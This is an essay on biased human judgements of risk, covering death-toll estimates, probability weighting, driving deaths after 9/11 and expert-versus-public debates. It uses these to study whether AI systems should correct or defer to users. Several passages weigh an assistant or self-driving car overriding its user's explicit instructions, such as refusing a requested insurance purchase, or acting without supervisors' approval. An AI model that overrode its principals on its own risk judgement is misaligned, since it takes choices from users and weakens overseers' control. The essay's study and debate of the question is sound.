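# Should AI Systems Correct or Defer to Biased Human Judgements of Risk?

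## How people misjudge rare dangers, and why AI systems inherit the problem

Risk perception is a person's judgement of how likely and how bad a danger is. Since the 1970s psychologists have compared such judgements with accident and mortality figures and found that people err in predictable ways. They fear some rare dangers far more than the statistics warrant and hardly notice others. AI systems now advise people about risks, act for them and learn from their feedback, so designers have to decide what a system should do when its estimate of a danger differs from the user's.

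Suppose a person faces a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing $10,000 over the next year and asks an AI assistant, which buys insurance on their behalf, for a policy that removes the risk. The policy costs $84, which the person is content to pay. The expected value of a gamble is the sum of its possible outcomes' values, each multiplied by its probability, so this one has an expected loss of $10 (0.001 × $10,000). An insurer has costs to cover, so nobody should expect a price of exactly $10, but $84 is more than eight times the expected loss. The assistant could defer to the person's judgement and buy the policy, inform them of its estimate and leave the choice to them, or override the order and keep the $84 in their account.

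Much depends on why a person would pay $84 to avoid a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing $10,000, but the order that reaches the assistant looks the same whatever the reason. The person may mistakenly believe the loss is likelier than it is. A risk-neutral buyer, one who chooses by expected value alone, would pay $84 if they thought the chance was about 1 in 119. Or the person may accept the 1 in 1,000 figure but be unable to pay the rent after losing $10,000. The price then reflects their risk attitude, meaning the weight a person gives to bad or uncertain outcomes when the probabilities are agreed. Or they may be able to repeat the figure correctly if asked and still choose as if it were larger.

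A systematic bias is an error in a predictable direction, so it does not average out over many judgements or people. If people's mistakes about risk were random instead, a system that learned from many people would be about right, since overestimates would offset underestimates. The best-known evidence that people's perception of risk is systematically biased comes from asking them about the causes of death in their country.

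### Estimating causes of death

Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978), in *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*, ran five experiments, four of which drew on a list of 41 causes of death, from smallpox, which no longer killed anyone in the United States, to heart disease. In one of them they told 40 students that motor vehicle accidents killed 50,000 Americans a year and asked for the yearly toll of the other forty causes. They dropped one student whose estimates were impossibly high and took the geometric mean of the rest, an average that a few wild guesses cannot dominate. Some of the results:

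| Cause of death | Students' estimate | Actual deaths per year |
|---|---|---|
| Botulism | 379 | 2 |
| Tornado | 688 | 90 |
| Asthma | 769 | 1,886 |
| Homicide | 8,441 | 18,860 |
| Suicide | 6,675 | 24,600 |
| Diabetes | 2,138 | 38,950 |
| Stroke | 10,668 | 209,100 |
| All cancers | 47,523 | 328,000 |

The students generally overestimated deaths from causes that kill fewer than about 800 people a year and underestimated deaths from more common causes, so their estimates spanned too narrow a range. They also gave very different estimates for causes with similar true tolls. Relative to how often each cause kills, their estimates were high for accidents, floods, tornadoes and cancer, and low for diabetes, heart disease, tuberculosis and asthma.

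Retellings of the study tend to confuse overestimating a cause of death relative to others with overestimating the number of deaths it causes. For example, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's review of Slovic's research, *The Laws of Fear* (2001), lists homicide and cancer among the causes that people overestimate. The students did rate both highly compared with other causes of about the same frequency, and they wrongly put homicide above suicide. But they underestimated the number of deaths from homicide by half and from cancer by a factor of seven. An assistant that lowered people's estimates of frightening dangers, on the assumption that people exaggerate them, would have made the students' homicide figure less accurate.

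The absolute numbers are also the least reliable part of the data. A second group of students, who were told that electrocution killed 1,000 people a year instead of being given the road-death figure, gave lower estimates for most of the causes. The ranking of the causes hardly changed between the groups, and it held up outside the student population too. When the experimenters asked members of the League of Women Voters, whom they regarded as some of the best-informed citizens in town, to compare pairs of causes, 77% said that all accidents combined killed more people than stroke, as did 80% of the students. Stroke actually killed almost twice as many.

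Lichtenstein and colleagues proposed that the uneven estimates probably came from the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. To test this, they counted the deaths that the local newspaper reported on 184 days. Homicide killed 23% fewer people than suicide, but it appeared 9.6 times as often and took up 15 times the space. The newspaper reported no deaths from diabetes or breast cancer. Of all the measures they tried, frequency in the newspaper was the best single predictor of which causes the students overestimated relative to their true toll. This correlation does not establish that the coverage caused the errors, because editors may print what readers already find striking.

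It also leaves open whether the error comes from people's minds or from the information they receive. Someone who accurately tallied what they read in that newspaper would have reached some of the same wrong answers. Pachur (2024) returned to the study with this question in mind in *The perception of dramatic risks: Biased media, but unbiased minds*, and the subtitle blames the information. The difference matters to designers because people with skewed information need better figures, but people who distort good figures may keep doing so after receiving them.

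In the 1978 experiments, the experimenters explained to 30 students how memory and publicity distort such judgements and asked them to resist the effect. These students did no better than 22 others who received no warning. But the warning named the sources of error without giving any death tolls, so we can infer little from this result about an assistant that could state the number.

### From a 1-in-1,000 chance to $84

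People can still distort risks when they are told the exact probabilities. Tversky and Kahneman (1992) measured this with 25 graduate students in *Advances in Prospect Theory*. A computer showed each student a gamble with its odds and expected value, then offered a series of choices between the gamble and various sure amounts to find the sure amount the student considered equivalent. The median student would accept a certain loss of $14 in place of a 1% chance of losing $400, which is an expected loss of only $4. The median student also valued a 1% chance of winning $400 at $12, the same pattern seen when people buy lottery tickets. When losses were likely, the preference reversed, and most students preferred to gamble rather than accept a sure loss of the same expected value.

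Probability weighting is the name for this: treating a stated probability in a choice as if it were larger or smaller than it is. Tversky and Kahneman summarised it in a formula with a single adjustable number, g:

w(p) = p^g / (p^g + (1 − p)^g)^(1/g)

Here p is the stated probability and w(p) is the weight it receives in the choice. With g equal to 1 the two are identical. For losses, the median student's choices gave a g of 0.69. In the insurance case p is 0.001, and the steps are short:

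- 0.001^0.69 is about 0.00851, and 0.999^0.69 is about 0.99931.
- Their sum, 1.00782, raised to the power 1/0.69, is about 1.0114.
- Dividing 0.00851 by 1.0114 gives a weight of about 0.0084.

Multiplying 0.0084 by $10,000 gives $84. The buyer in the example has heard the right probability but behaves as if it were more than eight times as large. This overweighting shrinks as the probability rises and then becomes underweighting. On the same curve, a stated 1% counts as about 4%, 10% as 17%, 50% as 45%, and 90% as 77%.

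The $84 is an illustration, not a measured price. The smallest probability in the experiment was 1%, the largest loss was $400, and the claim of good fit covers only probabilities between 5% and 95%, so applying the formula to 1 in 1,000 extrapolates well beyond the data. The calculation also assumes that losing $10,000 feels a hundred times as bad as losing $100. Tversky and Kahneman estimated that the pain of a loss grows a little more slowly than the amount, with an exponent of 0.88. Using that exponent lowers the acceptable price to about $44, still more than four times the expected loss. The people who have thought most about this kind of weighting disagree about whether it is an error or a legitimate way of caring about risk, and a later section covers their arguments.

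But the paper also warns that very small probabilities can be "either greatly overweighted or neglected altogether". A person who neglects the risk would turn down the same policy at $5.

### Reading about a danger and living with it

Whether people give a rare danger too much or too little weight depends partly on how they learned about it. In laboratory studies, some participants read the odds of a gamble, while others have to learn them by drawing outcomes one at a time. Those who read the odds tend to choose as though the rare outcome were more likely than it is, while those who sample tend to choose as though it were less likely. Psychologists call this difference the description-experience gap.

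People misjudge rare dangers partly because one person's experience is too limited to show how often they occur. Someone who runs a 1-in-1,000 risk every year for fifty years has about a 95% chance of never suffering the loss (0.999 to the power of 50). Most people in this position would therefore conclude from experience that the loss does not happen. The other 5% suffer it at least once in fifty years, which is at least twenty times the true rate. As a result, most people who rely on experience will underestimate the danger, and a small minority will greatly overestimate it.

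Insurance sales fit this account. Sunstein, citing Slovic's work, reports that people on flood plains are far less likely to buy insurance when there has been no recent flood, and that sales of earthquake insurance jump after an earthquake, then decline steadily as memories fade. The physical risk may not have changed in either case. If the person in the $84 example had instead lived at the same address for twenty years without incident, the assistant might face the opposite problem, a customer who refuses cheap and sensible insurance.

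Current survey data show both alarm and neglect, though they are a rougher measure. *The Quiet Hazards* (2026), the latest report on a worldwide poll by the safety charity Lloyd's Register Foundation, records whether adults worried about various hazards and whether each had seriously harmed them in the past two years. Wildfires worried 56% and had harmed 8%, while the air they breathe worried 52% and had harmed 12%. The gap between worry and harm does not prove that anyone is mistaken, because people may worry about harm at any time in the future, whereas the harm question covers only two years. Self-reports probably also understate the harm from polluted air, because it damages health slowly and people may not connect an illness with it.

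The comparison between countries is more informative. Where fine-particle pollution is at least seven times the World Health Organization's guideline, the median share of people reporting harm from the air is 8% and the median share worried about it is 44%. Where pollution is two to three times the guideline, fewer people report harm (5%) but more worry (51%). Lloyd's Register Foundation suggests possible reasons including media coverage, competing priorities and people getting used to conditions they cannot escape. The country medians cannot show which reason is right, because countries differ in much besides their air. People harmed by a hazard can also be more worried about it. Among people with no experience of wildfire harm, 23% were very worried about it, compared with 60% of those it had harmed personally. The figure was lower, at 42%, among those who had been harmed and also knew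 others who had, which the Foundation interprets as a sign of habituation.

The US Environmental Protection Agency met the same mixture on a larger scale in the late 1980s, when it compared the public's ranking of environmental problems with that of its own experts. Sunstein, citing a 1990 report in *Science*, says the public's five greatest health worries included nuclear accidents, radioactive waste, hazardous waste dumps and industrial pollution of rivers and lakes. The experts rated none of these "high" and did not rank the two nuclear items at all. Indoor air pollution and indoor radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses from the ground, were at the bottom of the public's list, but the experts rated both "high". This disagreement is weaker evidence of error than the death tolls, because a ranking can reflect more than expected harm. Some people may have been expressing dread, which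 defenders of deference count as a value in its own right. But it is hard to explain radon's low rank that way, and ignorance of the hazard seems a more likely reason.

### How the judgements reach AI systems

Developers train a large language model to predict the next piece of text in a very large body of writing, and then usually train it further to answer questions and carry out tasks. In *Anticipating Safety Issues in E2E Conversational AI*, Dinan, Abercrombie and colleagues (2021) pointed out that models can reproduce and even amplify the stereotypes in their training text. Models might pick up distortions from lopsided coverage of death and disaster in the same way. How well models estimate risks has to be measured, but even a model with excellent estimates would take in human misjudgements from its users, raters and supervisors.

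Users pass on their misjudgements of risk through their requests. The person who wants the $84 policy doesn't mention a probability, but the request rests on a judgement of the danger, and an assistant that simply carries out orders will act on it. Requests can reflect too little fear as well as too much. Dinan and colleagues reproduce an exchange from an earlier test of voice assistants, in which a participant told Apple's Siri that they were taking OxyContin, an opioid painkiller, and asked how many drinks they could have that evening. Siri set an alarm for ten o'clock. The participant concluded that drinking was safe until ten, a misunderstanding that could have killed them. Siri was then far simpler than a current language model, but any system that takes a request as given can fail in the same way to correct a user's false idea of the danger.

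Ratings reach further than requests, because they change the model for everyone. Developers have the model write two answers to the same question and ask people which they prefer. They collect many such comparisons and fit a second program to them, a reward model, which gives each answer a score r. The usual formula links the scores to the raters' choices:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

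The developers adjust the reward model until these probabilities match the recorded choices as closely as possible. They then train the language model to write answers that earn high scores, often with a penalty for drifting too far from the model they started with. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Some developers skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the comparisons. Most developers combine human ratings with other signals, such as written rules or automatic checks of correctness.

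Suppose one of the questions is about the insurance policy. Answer A recommends buying it and dwells on what a $10,000 loss would do to a household. Answer B explains that the expected loss is $10 and suggests keeping the money. If 70% of raters prefer A, the formula gives A a lead of ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. Hiring more raters would make that estimate more precise but would not move it towards B, because a bias that most raters share does not average out. The developers are trying to estimate what people want from their choices, orders or ratings, which is called reward inference. The comparisons record that people preferred A, but not whether they valued security or overestimated the danger, and the trained model will give the same sort of answer to users who do neither.

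Supervisors approve or refuse an AI system's purchases while it works, decide which of its actions need permission, and stop it when something alarms them. A supervisor who judges danger by news coverage will tend to stop the system over vivid but improbable accidents, and to approve many actions that risk duller, more likely ones without checking them closely. When developers also train the model on those approvals and refusals, they build the supervisor's judgement into it, much as they do with a rater's.

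The Environmental Protection Agency had something like this arrangement, with people in place of machines. Its experts worked under political supervision, and the agency noted with some concern that its policies and budget seemed to follow the public's priorities more closely than the experts'. An AI system that estimated risks better than its supervisors would be in a similar position. Its estimates would matter only where the supervisors accepted them or its designers had allowed it to act without the supervisors' approval.

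## The case for correcting people

People who overpay for safety or ignore a real danger usually want what everyone else wants, which is to stay alive, healthy and solvent. They are wrong about a fact that bears on those aims. An assistant that acts on the mistake carries out their instructions but leaves them worse off by their own standards. Supporters of correction therefore want it to inform people of its estimate, and some would let it override them. (A later section covers a proof that a robot can, under certain assumptions, serve a person better than by always obeying.)

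Much of the argument for correction comes from an older debate about whether governments should follow or correct the public's judgements of risk, a choice that designers of AI systems now face too.

### Errors of fact and public policy

Sunstein's article *The Laws of Fear*, published in the Harvard Law Review in 2002, reviews the work of Paul Slovic, a psychologist who worked on the causes-of-death study. Sunstein describes two schools of thought about regulation. Technocrats want regulators to follow the evidence and to educate the public when it gets the facts wrong. Populists want a democratic government to respond to what its citizens fear, partly because experts are fallible too. Sunstein mostly sides with the technocrats because he thinks the public's fears rest largely on errors of fact, and that these errors do harm when they shape policy.

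Sunstein takes some of his evidence from surveys in which Slovic put the same statements to toxicologists and the public. Many lay people, sometimes a majority, agreed that no level of exposure to a cancer-causing agent is safe, and that anyone exposed to a carcinogen is likely to get cancer. Most toxicologists disagreed. Sunstein thinks many people treat safety as all or nothing and largely ignore the dose. A voter who thinks this way has reason to support spending almost any amount to remove the last trace of a chemical.

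Politicians respond to such demands, and the money they spend on a tiny risk is no longer available for a large one. Sunstein, citing research by Tammy Tengs and John Graham, says spending the money more sensibly could prevent tens of thousands of deaths, free tens of billions of dollars for other uses, or do some of each. These deaths are easy to overlook because nobody can name the people who die because the money went elsewhere.

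Widespread agreement that something is dangerous is a weak reason not to correct people, because people get many of their beliefs about risk from each other. Sunstein describes an unsure person who adopts a friend's worry, and a third person who would have dismissed the danger but gives in to the other two. An observer would see three worried people, although only one judged the risk independently. Similarly, a developer who collects ratings from people who follow the same news may get far fewer independent judgements than there are raters.

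Stephen Breyer and Howard Margolis sided with Sunstein. Breyer, who later joined the US Supreme Court, argued in *Breaking the Vicious Circle* (1993) that the government spent too much on small problems and too little on large ones. He proposed a body of risk specialists who would move resources from the small problems to the large ones, subject to democratic override. Margolis argued in *Dealing with Risk* that experts and the public disagree because people often notice only the dangers of an activity or only its benefits, while experts usually consider both. When people notice only the dangers, they demand that someone stop the activity, and when they notice only the benefits, they think regulators are fussing.

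In Margolis's example, parents demanded the removal of asbestos from New York schools, although experts considered the risk very small. The parents turned against the work when they learned that it would close schools for weeks. This suggests that their original demand did not reflect a settled view of how much they would give up for safety. It doesn't prove that they had been mistaken about asbestos, since the closures could have changed their minds even if they had judged the risk correctly. But an assistant that described only the danger, or only the disruption of avoiding it, would have got a misleading answer from them.

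Slovic argued that people who disagree with experts may be expressing values that the experts leave out, an argument the next section takes up. Sunstein doubts that values explain most of the disagreement. In one of Slovic's rankings of ninety hazards, the public put smoking ninth and marijuana 85th. Smoking tobacco is no less voluntary than smoking marijuana, and its risks are no more unfairly distributed, so it seems likelier that people believed tobacco was deadlier. Sunstein suggests testing this by asking people how many deaths they expect from each hazard. If their estimates match the experts' but their fears still differ, values probably explain the difference. Errors probably explain it if people's fears follow their mistaken estimates. The causes-of-death study had already shown that people get the numbers wrong, but Sunstein accepts that nobody had worked out how much of the disagreement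 those errors explained.

He concedes that some deaths are worse than others, for instance because they involve more suffering, and that society can reasonably give extra weight to dangers that are hard to avoid or that fall mainly on children. He calls experts who consider only the number of lives at stake "genuinely obtuse". He also concedes that experts have their own biases. For example, toxicologists who worked for industry were far more optimistic about chemicals than those in government or universities. And he accepts that regulation needs public confidence, even when public distrust isn't fully rational, so a government that relies on statistics alone will probably defeat its own aims.

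Sunstein raises the possibility that fear matters whether or not the facts justify it, but he does not settle the point. Supporters of correction have good reason to count even unjustified fear as a harm, because it is unpleasant, spoils sleep, and keeps people from things they would enjoy. Accurate information can relieve a mistaken fear, which gives an assistant another reason to provide it. But Sunstein also reports a finding that discussing a very unlikely danger makes people more worried about it, even when most of the discussion consists of trustworthy assurances. An assistant that volunteers crash statistics to a nervous flyer may therefore make the flyer more afraid.

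Sunstein concludes that government should "respond to people's values, not to their errors". Direct evidence that people die from misplaced fear would support that conclusion, and researchers have looked for it in American road statistics for 2001 and 2002.

### Driving instead of flying after September 2001

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many Americans avoided flying. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer suspected that some of them drove instead and died on the roads as a result. His *Dread Risk, September 11, and Fatal Traffic Accidents* (2004) estimated that there were 353 extra road deaths in the last three months of 2001, as Science News reported in *9/11's Fatal Road Toll*. His *Out of the Frying Pan into the Fire* (2006) extended the analysis to the first eighteen months after the attacks.

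No agency records how many people cancel a flight and take the car, so he looked for indirect signs. Airline passenger miles in October, November and December 2001 were 20%, 17% and 12% lower than a year earlier. Road traffic grew faster than usual, and at first it grew fastest on rural interstate highways, where much long-distance driving takes place:

| Period | Growth in miles driven over the previous year, all roads | Rural interstates |
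|---|---|---|
| January–August 2001 | 0.9% | 1% |
| October–December 2001 | 2.8% | 5.2% |
| January–March 2002 | 3.1% | 3.7% |
| April–September 2002 | 2.9% | 2.2% |
| October 2002–March 2003 | 0.5% | −0.2% |

Gigerenzer then compared the number of fatal crashes in each month with the average for the same month in 1996–2000. In the first eight months of 2001, there were on average only nine more a month than in the earlier years. From October 2001 to September 2002, every month was above the average, and most were above the highest figure for that month in the previous five years. After subtracting the nine a month, he counted 317 extra fatal crashes in 2001 and 1,188 in 2002, or 1,505 in total. Each fatal crash killed 1.06 people on average, which gives 1,595 deaths. That is about six times the 256 people he counts as killed on the four hijacked planes.

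The surplus was about 125 crashes a month, on a baseline of 2,500 to 3,500. A rise of that size would be unremarkable in a single month, but chance is a much less likely explanation for twelve in a row that began just after the attacks and ended when traffic growth fell back. Gigerenzer still called the number an estimate, because a non-experimental study cannot rule out every other explanation.

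Other researchers have disputed the reasoning and the cause. A reply by Kuss, *Dread Risk, September 11, and Fatal Traffic Accidents: An Example of the Ecological Fallacy?*, questioned the use of national totals. The ecological fallacy is drawing conclusions about individuals from figures for a whole group. National figures showing less flying, more driving and more deaths in the same months cannot establish that the people who stopped flying were in the cars that crashed.

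Stress is a rival explanation for the rise in road deaths after the September 11 attacks. *Driving Under the Influence (of Stress)*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes research by Alexander Rothman and colleagues, whose comparison of regions found an increase in deaths only in the Northeast, close to the attacks. If people there were driving badly because they were distressed, some of the victims may never have considered flying. State records for the last three months of 2001 give both explanations some support. Deaths tended to rise most where driving had risen most, as expected if people had switched from planes to cars. But deaths per mile driven also rose, by about 4% across the country and almost 11% in the Northeast, which extra driving alone would not explain.

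People may also have switched to driving for reasons other than fear. Schneier (2013), in *Excess Automobile Deaths as a Result of 9/11*, quotes an estimate that the delays and costs of new airport security have led to 500 or more extra road deaths a year, because passengers on short routes decided to drive. Someone who drives to avoid a two-hour queue may not have misjudged any risk. Even if fear doesn't explain all the deaths, Gigerenzer's total is not necessarily too high. Economists who controlled for weather, road conditions and existing trends attributed as many as 2,300 driving deaths to the attacks.

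So the evidence that the attacks led to many road deaths is fairly strong, but the number due to misplaced fear is uncertain and could be well below 1,595. Nobody in October 2001 knew whether more hijackings would follow, but few people who switched from flying to driving can have had good grounds for believing that driving was safer. Gigerenzer cites a calculation that driving 12 miles carries about the same risk of death as a nonstop flight. On that figure, driving 300 miles was about 25 times as risky as flying, so flying would have had to become 25 times as dangerous before driving was the safer choice.

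After bombs on Madrid commuter trains killed about 200 people in March 2004, people in Spain avoided trains, as Americans had avoided planes, but López-Rousseau (2005), in *Avoiding the Death Risk of Avoiding a Dread Risk*, found that road deaths did not rise. Gigerenzer, discussing the same data, notes that highway traffic fell, and suggests this was because Spain had less of a car culture, better public transport and a long experience of terrorism. A frightened person who stays at home may lose very little. To judge whether a fear is dangerous, an assistant therefore has to find out what the person will do instead.

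In the American case, Gigerenzer recommended telling the public how the risks of driving and flying compare. He expected this to help some people control their reactions, but not to change everyone's behaviour. A travel assistant could also state this comparison before booking a hire car. His figures don't directly support refusing to book the car. The best-developed argument for overriding people in this way starts from the number of decisions an AI maker controls.

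### One maker and millions of decisions

A personal AI assistant acts for a single user, but the company that designs it sets a rule for millions of people, as a government does. The philosopher Johanna Thoma argues in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents* that this affects how much caution designers should build in. The underlying question is on whose behalf an artificial agent makes decisions, which she calls the moral proxy problem. The agent could stand in for its user, or for the designers and regulators who determine the behavior of many such agents.

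One of her examples is a self-driving car in the left lane of a British dual carriageway. Someone is stumbling along the roadside ahead, and a car carrying two people is approaching from behind in the right lane. If the self-driving car stays in its lane, it has a 0.3% chance of killing the pedestrian. If it changes lanes, it has a 0.1% chance of a collision that kills both people in the other car. Its own passenger is safe either way. The expected number of deaths is 0.003 for staying and 0.002 for changing, so a risk-neutral car changes lanes. Thoma thinks that many people would stay in lane, even with time to reflect, to rule out killing two people. She considers this neither irrational nor immoral.

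Suppose a designer has to settle 100,000 such cases at once. If the cars never change lanes, they will kill about 300 people (100,000 × 0.003), compared with about 200 if they always do. Thoma calculates that always changing lanes has only about a 0.7% chance of killing more than 250 people. The chance that it kills more people than never changing lanes is smaller still, roughly 1 in 10,000. A driver who faces the choice once can reasonably worry about the worse of two unlikely outcomes, but a designer who acted on that worry would almost certainly cause more deaths. Thoma regards such caution in a designer as unreasonable.

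The number of repetitions needed depends on how much better the riskier option is. Thoma also describes a rescue centre that can save one person for certain or take a 50% chance of saving three. Over a hundred independent emergencies, she puts the chance that gambling saves fewer people than playing safe at under 0.5%. In another version the chance of saving three is only 34%, and a risk-neutral agent would still gamble, because that saves 1.02 lives on average rather than 1. She does not work out the odds for repeating this version, but over a hundred emergencies gambling would still have about a 46% chance of saving fewer people, and it would take roughly 27,000 emergencies to bring that down to 1%. The designer of a popular product may well face that many cases, but a single hospital or ambulance service may not.

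Thoma's argument would justify more intervention than Sunstein's. Sunstein wants policy to rest on accurate beliefs. The cautious driver in Thoma's example already has accurate beliefs about the probabilities, so a car that changes lanes overrides the driver's attitude to risk. Thoma points out that designers already override risk attitudes by default, often without acknowledging it, because they normally build systems to maximise the expected value of some measure of success.

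She does not conclude that designers' preferences should always override users'. Users have reason to accept a common rule when everyone gains from coordination, as when cars drive in a way that prevents traffic jams. The lane-changing cases don't interact in this way, so a common rule would change how each car responds to the odds it faces but not the odds themselves. It therefore gives a user who preferred to stay in lane no reason to reconsider.

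Thoma thinks either choice has a serious drawback. Designers who build in the user's caution accept an overall outcome that is almost certainly worse. Those who build in risk neutrality will produce machines that sometimes act against the considered judgement of the people they serve, and companies or governments will control decisions that used to belong to individuals. Users may also feel responsible for a death that their car caused by following a policy they would have rejected. In a shorter essay, Thoma says that the right answer isn't obvious and may vary with context.

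Contexts differ in who bears the risk. In the lane-changing case, the pedestrian and the two people in the other car bear it. Suppose these three could choose a policy before learning which of them would be on foot. Each would have a 0.1% chance of dying if the car stayed in lane and about a 0.067% chance if it changed. Even someone very cautious about their own life would want it to change lanes. The user's preference for staying in lane concerns other people's lives, and it is doubtful that it should override their own preference.

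If an assistant refused to buy the $84 insurance policy for a million users, they would together save $84 million in premiums and lose about $10 million. That total is favourable from the maker's point of view, but around 1,000 users would lose $10,000 each. The other users' savings would not reach them unless somebody pooled the money, which is the service an insurer charges for. Thoma observes that imposing a choice on someone is paternalistic only if the choice was rightly theirs to make. Whether to insure one's own savings clearly seems to be such a choice. The argument from scale therefore gives designers a good reason to override a user's caution when the danger falls on others, but a much weaker one when the user would bear the loss alone.

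### When every copy makes the same mistake

Thoma's calculation assumes that the cases are independent, so that a loss in one does not make a loss in another more likely. Many risks are not independent. Suppose the million users in the insurance example all live in one river valley, and the danger is a flood that would hit them all at once. The expected loss is still $10 million a year, but it now comes from a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of losing $10 billion. Adding more users makes the possible disaster larger without making the total loss any more predictable.

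The calculation also depends on the cars having the right probabilities. Suppose, in a case Thoma does not discuss, that the true chance of a fatal collision when changing lanes is 0.2% instead of 0.1%. All the cars have the same software, so they all make the same mistake, and always changing lanes kills about 400 people (100,000 × 0.002 × 2). That is about a hundred more deaths than if the cars never changed lanes, instead of the expected hundred fewer. The last column gives the death toll if half the drivers changed lanes, as might happen if they all decided for themselves.

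| True chance of a fatal collision when changing lanes | Always change | Never change | Half change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 200 | 300 | 250 |
| 0.2% | 400 | 300 | 350 |

The estimate doesn't have to be far off for this to matter. Changing lanes stops being the better policy once the true chance passes 0.15%. Drivers who disagree with each other avoid the worst result in each row but never get the best one.

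Uncertainty about the estimate also undermines the claim that designers have no reason to be cautious. Suppose they think there is a 70% chance that the 0.1% figure is right and a 30% chance that the true figure is 0.2%. Always changing lanes would then cause 260 expected deaths, still below 300, so a risk-neutral designer would choose it. But there is a 30% chance that about 400 people will die. Repetition doesn't reduce this risk, because a wrong estimate is wrong in every case, so the designer is in effect taking one large gamble instead of 100,000 small ones. If an individual driver may reasonably refuse a gamble with a better expected value because of how badly it could turn out, it is hard to see why the designer may not.

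One good answer from supporters of correction is that people also make the same mistakes as each other. Leaving the decision to 100,000 drivers may therefore produce nearly the same error in all of them, and possibly a larger error than the software would make.

The second is that a maker can find and repair a shared mistake. The maker in this example estimated a 0.1% chance of a fatal collision, so it would expect about 10 in the first 10,000 cases. If the true chance were 0.2%, there would be about 20, and a count that high would occur only about once in 300 times if the original estimate were right. By then the cars would have killed around 40 people, compared with 30 if they had stayed in lane. The maker could then avoid most of the remaining harm by changing the software in every car, which is much faster than changing how 100,000 drivers behave.

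Experience can correct an estimate of risk only if the danger is common enough to leave a record. If the chance of a fatal collision is one in a million, 10,000 cases would most likely produce no deaths, whether the estimate was accurate or half the true figure. A maker would then have to rely on its model for much longer before experience could correct it.

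## The case for deferring to people

A machine's estimate of risk may be wrong, which is a reason to be careful about correcting people. Defenders of deference also have arguments that would hold even if the estimate were right. One is that people reasonably care about more than the number of deaths. Another is that their fears reflect a view of how society ought to work. An older argument is that people should have the final say over risks to themselves, even though they make plain mistakes about danger.

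### What dread adds to a death toll

In the 1970s Slovic and his colleagues began asking people to rate the riskiness of long lists of activities and technologies, from bicycles to nuclear power. Participants in these psychometric studies also scored each hazard on seven-point scales for qualities other than its death toll, such as how much they dreaded it, whether they could control it, whether it could kill many people at once and whether it threatened future generations. The researchers then used factor analysis, a statistical method that combines scales that rise and fall together into a few broader ones.

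Two factors accounted for most of the differences between hazards. The more important one, which Slovic called dread, was high for hazards that seem uncontrollable, catastrophic, involuntary and unfair in whom they harm. The other, unfamiliarity, was high for hazards that are new, hard to observe, slow to take effect and poorly understood. Nuclear power scored high on both. The public's overall risk ratings followed dread closely and yearly deaths only loosely, whereas experts' ratings followed yearly deaths closely.

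Slovic concluded that the public has a richer idea of risk than experts do, one that "reflects legitimate concerns that are typically omitted from expert risk assessments". He called the two outlooks rival rationalities. On this view, a person who fears a reactor more than a road may have the death counts right but mind a death more when somebody else imposed the danger, or when the same accident would kill a whole town. People also seem willing to pay more to prevent a death from cancer than a sudden one. To account for such concerns, the Environmental Protection Agency raised the monetary value of the risk by 7% in a side calculation for its arsenic rule, because people had not chosen the exposure and could not control it.

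Sunstein proposed testing whether people's fears follow their own estimates of the death toll, and their fear of nuclear power did not. Slovic, Baruch Fischhoff and Sarah Lichtenstein had asked students and members of the League of Women Voters about thirty activities. Both groups rated nuclear power the riskiest, yet gave it the lowest estimate of deaths in an average year. They also expected around a hundred times as many deaths in a disastrous year, so the prospect of catastrophe seems the best explanation of their fear. But somebody can reasonably put extra weight on avoiding a disaster and still be wrong about how likely one is.

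For most hazards the evidence is harder to interpret. The experimenters supplied the rating scales, so participants did not volunteer control or fairness as reasons for their fears. As Sunstein points out, someone who thinks pesticides kill many people will probably also rate them as dreadful and uncontrollable when asked. The ratings would then result from the fear and could not explain it. "Dread" is an especially doubtful explanation, since it means little more than fear.

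Margolis, in *A New Account of Expert/Lay Conflicts of Risk Intuition*, objects to a list of nineteen factors said to cause public concern about risks. Another researcher compiled the list from psychometric studies. It includes trust, media attention and effects on children, but not expected harm. Yet people worried about a substance first say that it is dangerous when asked about it. Margolis finds it bizarre to suppose that likely damage hardly matters to them, and he suspects that many of the nineteen factors are rationalisations. In 1986 a truck carrying low-level nuclear waste took a wrong turn in New York and jammed under an overpass. Nobody was hurt and nothing leaked, but local journalists covered the story intensely because of the cargo. In this case, concern about nuclear waste led to the media attention that the list treats as a cause of concern.

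Voluntariness is just as hard to define. People tend to regard driving as a voluntary risk, although many cannot get to work without a car and nobody chooses to meet a drunk driver. They regard pesticides as an involuntary risk, although many shoppers could buy food grown without them. Sunstein would instead ask whether people know about the risk and how difficult or expensive it would be to avoid, and an assistant can often find out both.

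Some of Slovic's other experiments also make it harder to treat fear as a careful valuation. *Democratic Decision Making and the Psychology of Risk* (Christiansen and Hallsson, 2017) reports that people who hear that an unfamiliar technology is very risky tend to conclude that it has few benefits, though nobody has told them anything about its benefits. Hearing that the benefits are large likewise makes them think the risk is low. They seem to judge both from a general good or bad feeling about the technology. The psychometric studies therefore give an assistant good reason to ask a frightened user about control, fairness and catastrophe, but not to assume that these concerns explain the fear.

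### Fear as an expression of values

People who disagree about one danger tend to disagree about others that have little to do with it. Americans who doubt that the climate is warming are also more likely to think nuclear power is safe and to want less gun control. Careless reasoning doesn't explain this pattern well. Christiansen and Hallsson argue that if one political camp simply relied more on mental shortcuts, it would disagree with scientists on every subject, which it doesn't.

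Kahan, Slovic and colleagues (2005) offered another explanation in *Fear of Democracy*, their review of *Laws of Fear*, the book in which Sunstein extended his case for expert regulation. They argued that people form beliefs about danger that reflect and reinforce their picture of a good society, and called this the cultural evaluator model. In a blog post, *Secret Ambition of Cass Sunstein* (2005), one of the reviewers wrote that people "adopt the stance toward risk that best expresses their values".

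The model places people's outlooks on two scales. One runs from wanting individuals and markets to solve problems to wanting the community to do it, and the other from favouring firm ranks and roles to favouring equality. A person who admires business and self-reliance has a motive to doubt that industry is poisoning people, because accepting it would discredit the people they admire and invite the state to intervene. Someone who sees commerce as a source of inequality will find the same claim easy to believe. In surveys, these values predicted people's perceptions of risk better than their race, gender, economic status or political orientation did. These correlations cannot show that the values caused the beliefs, but experiments have since tested that more directly.

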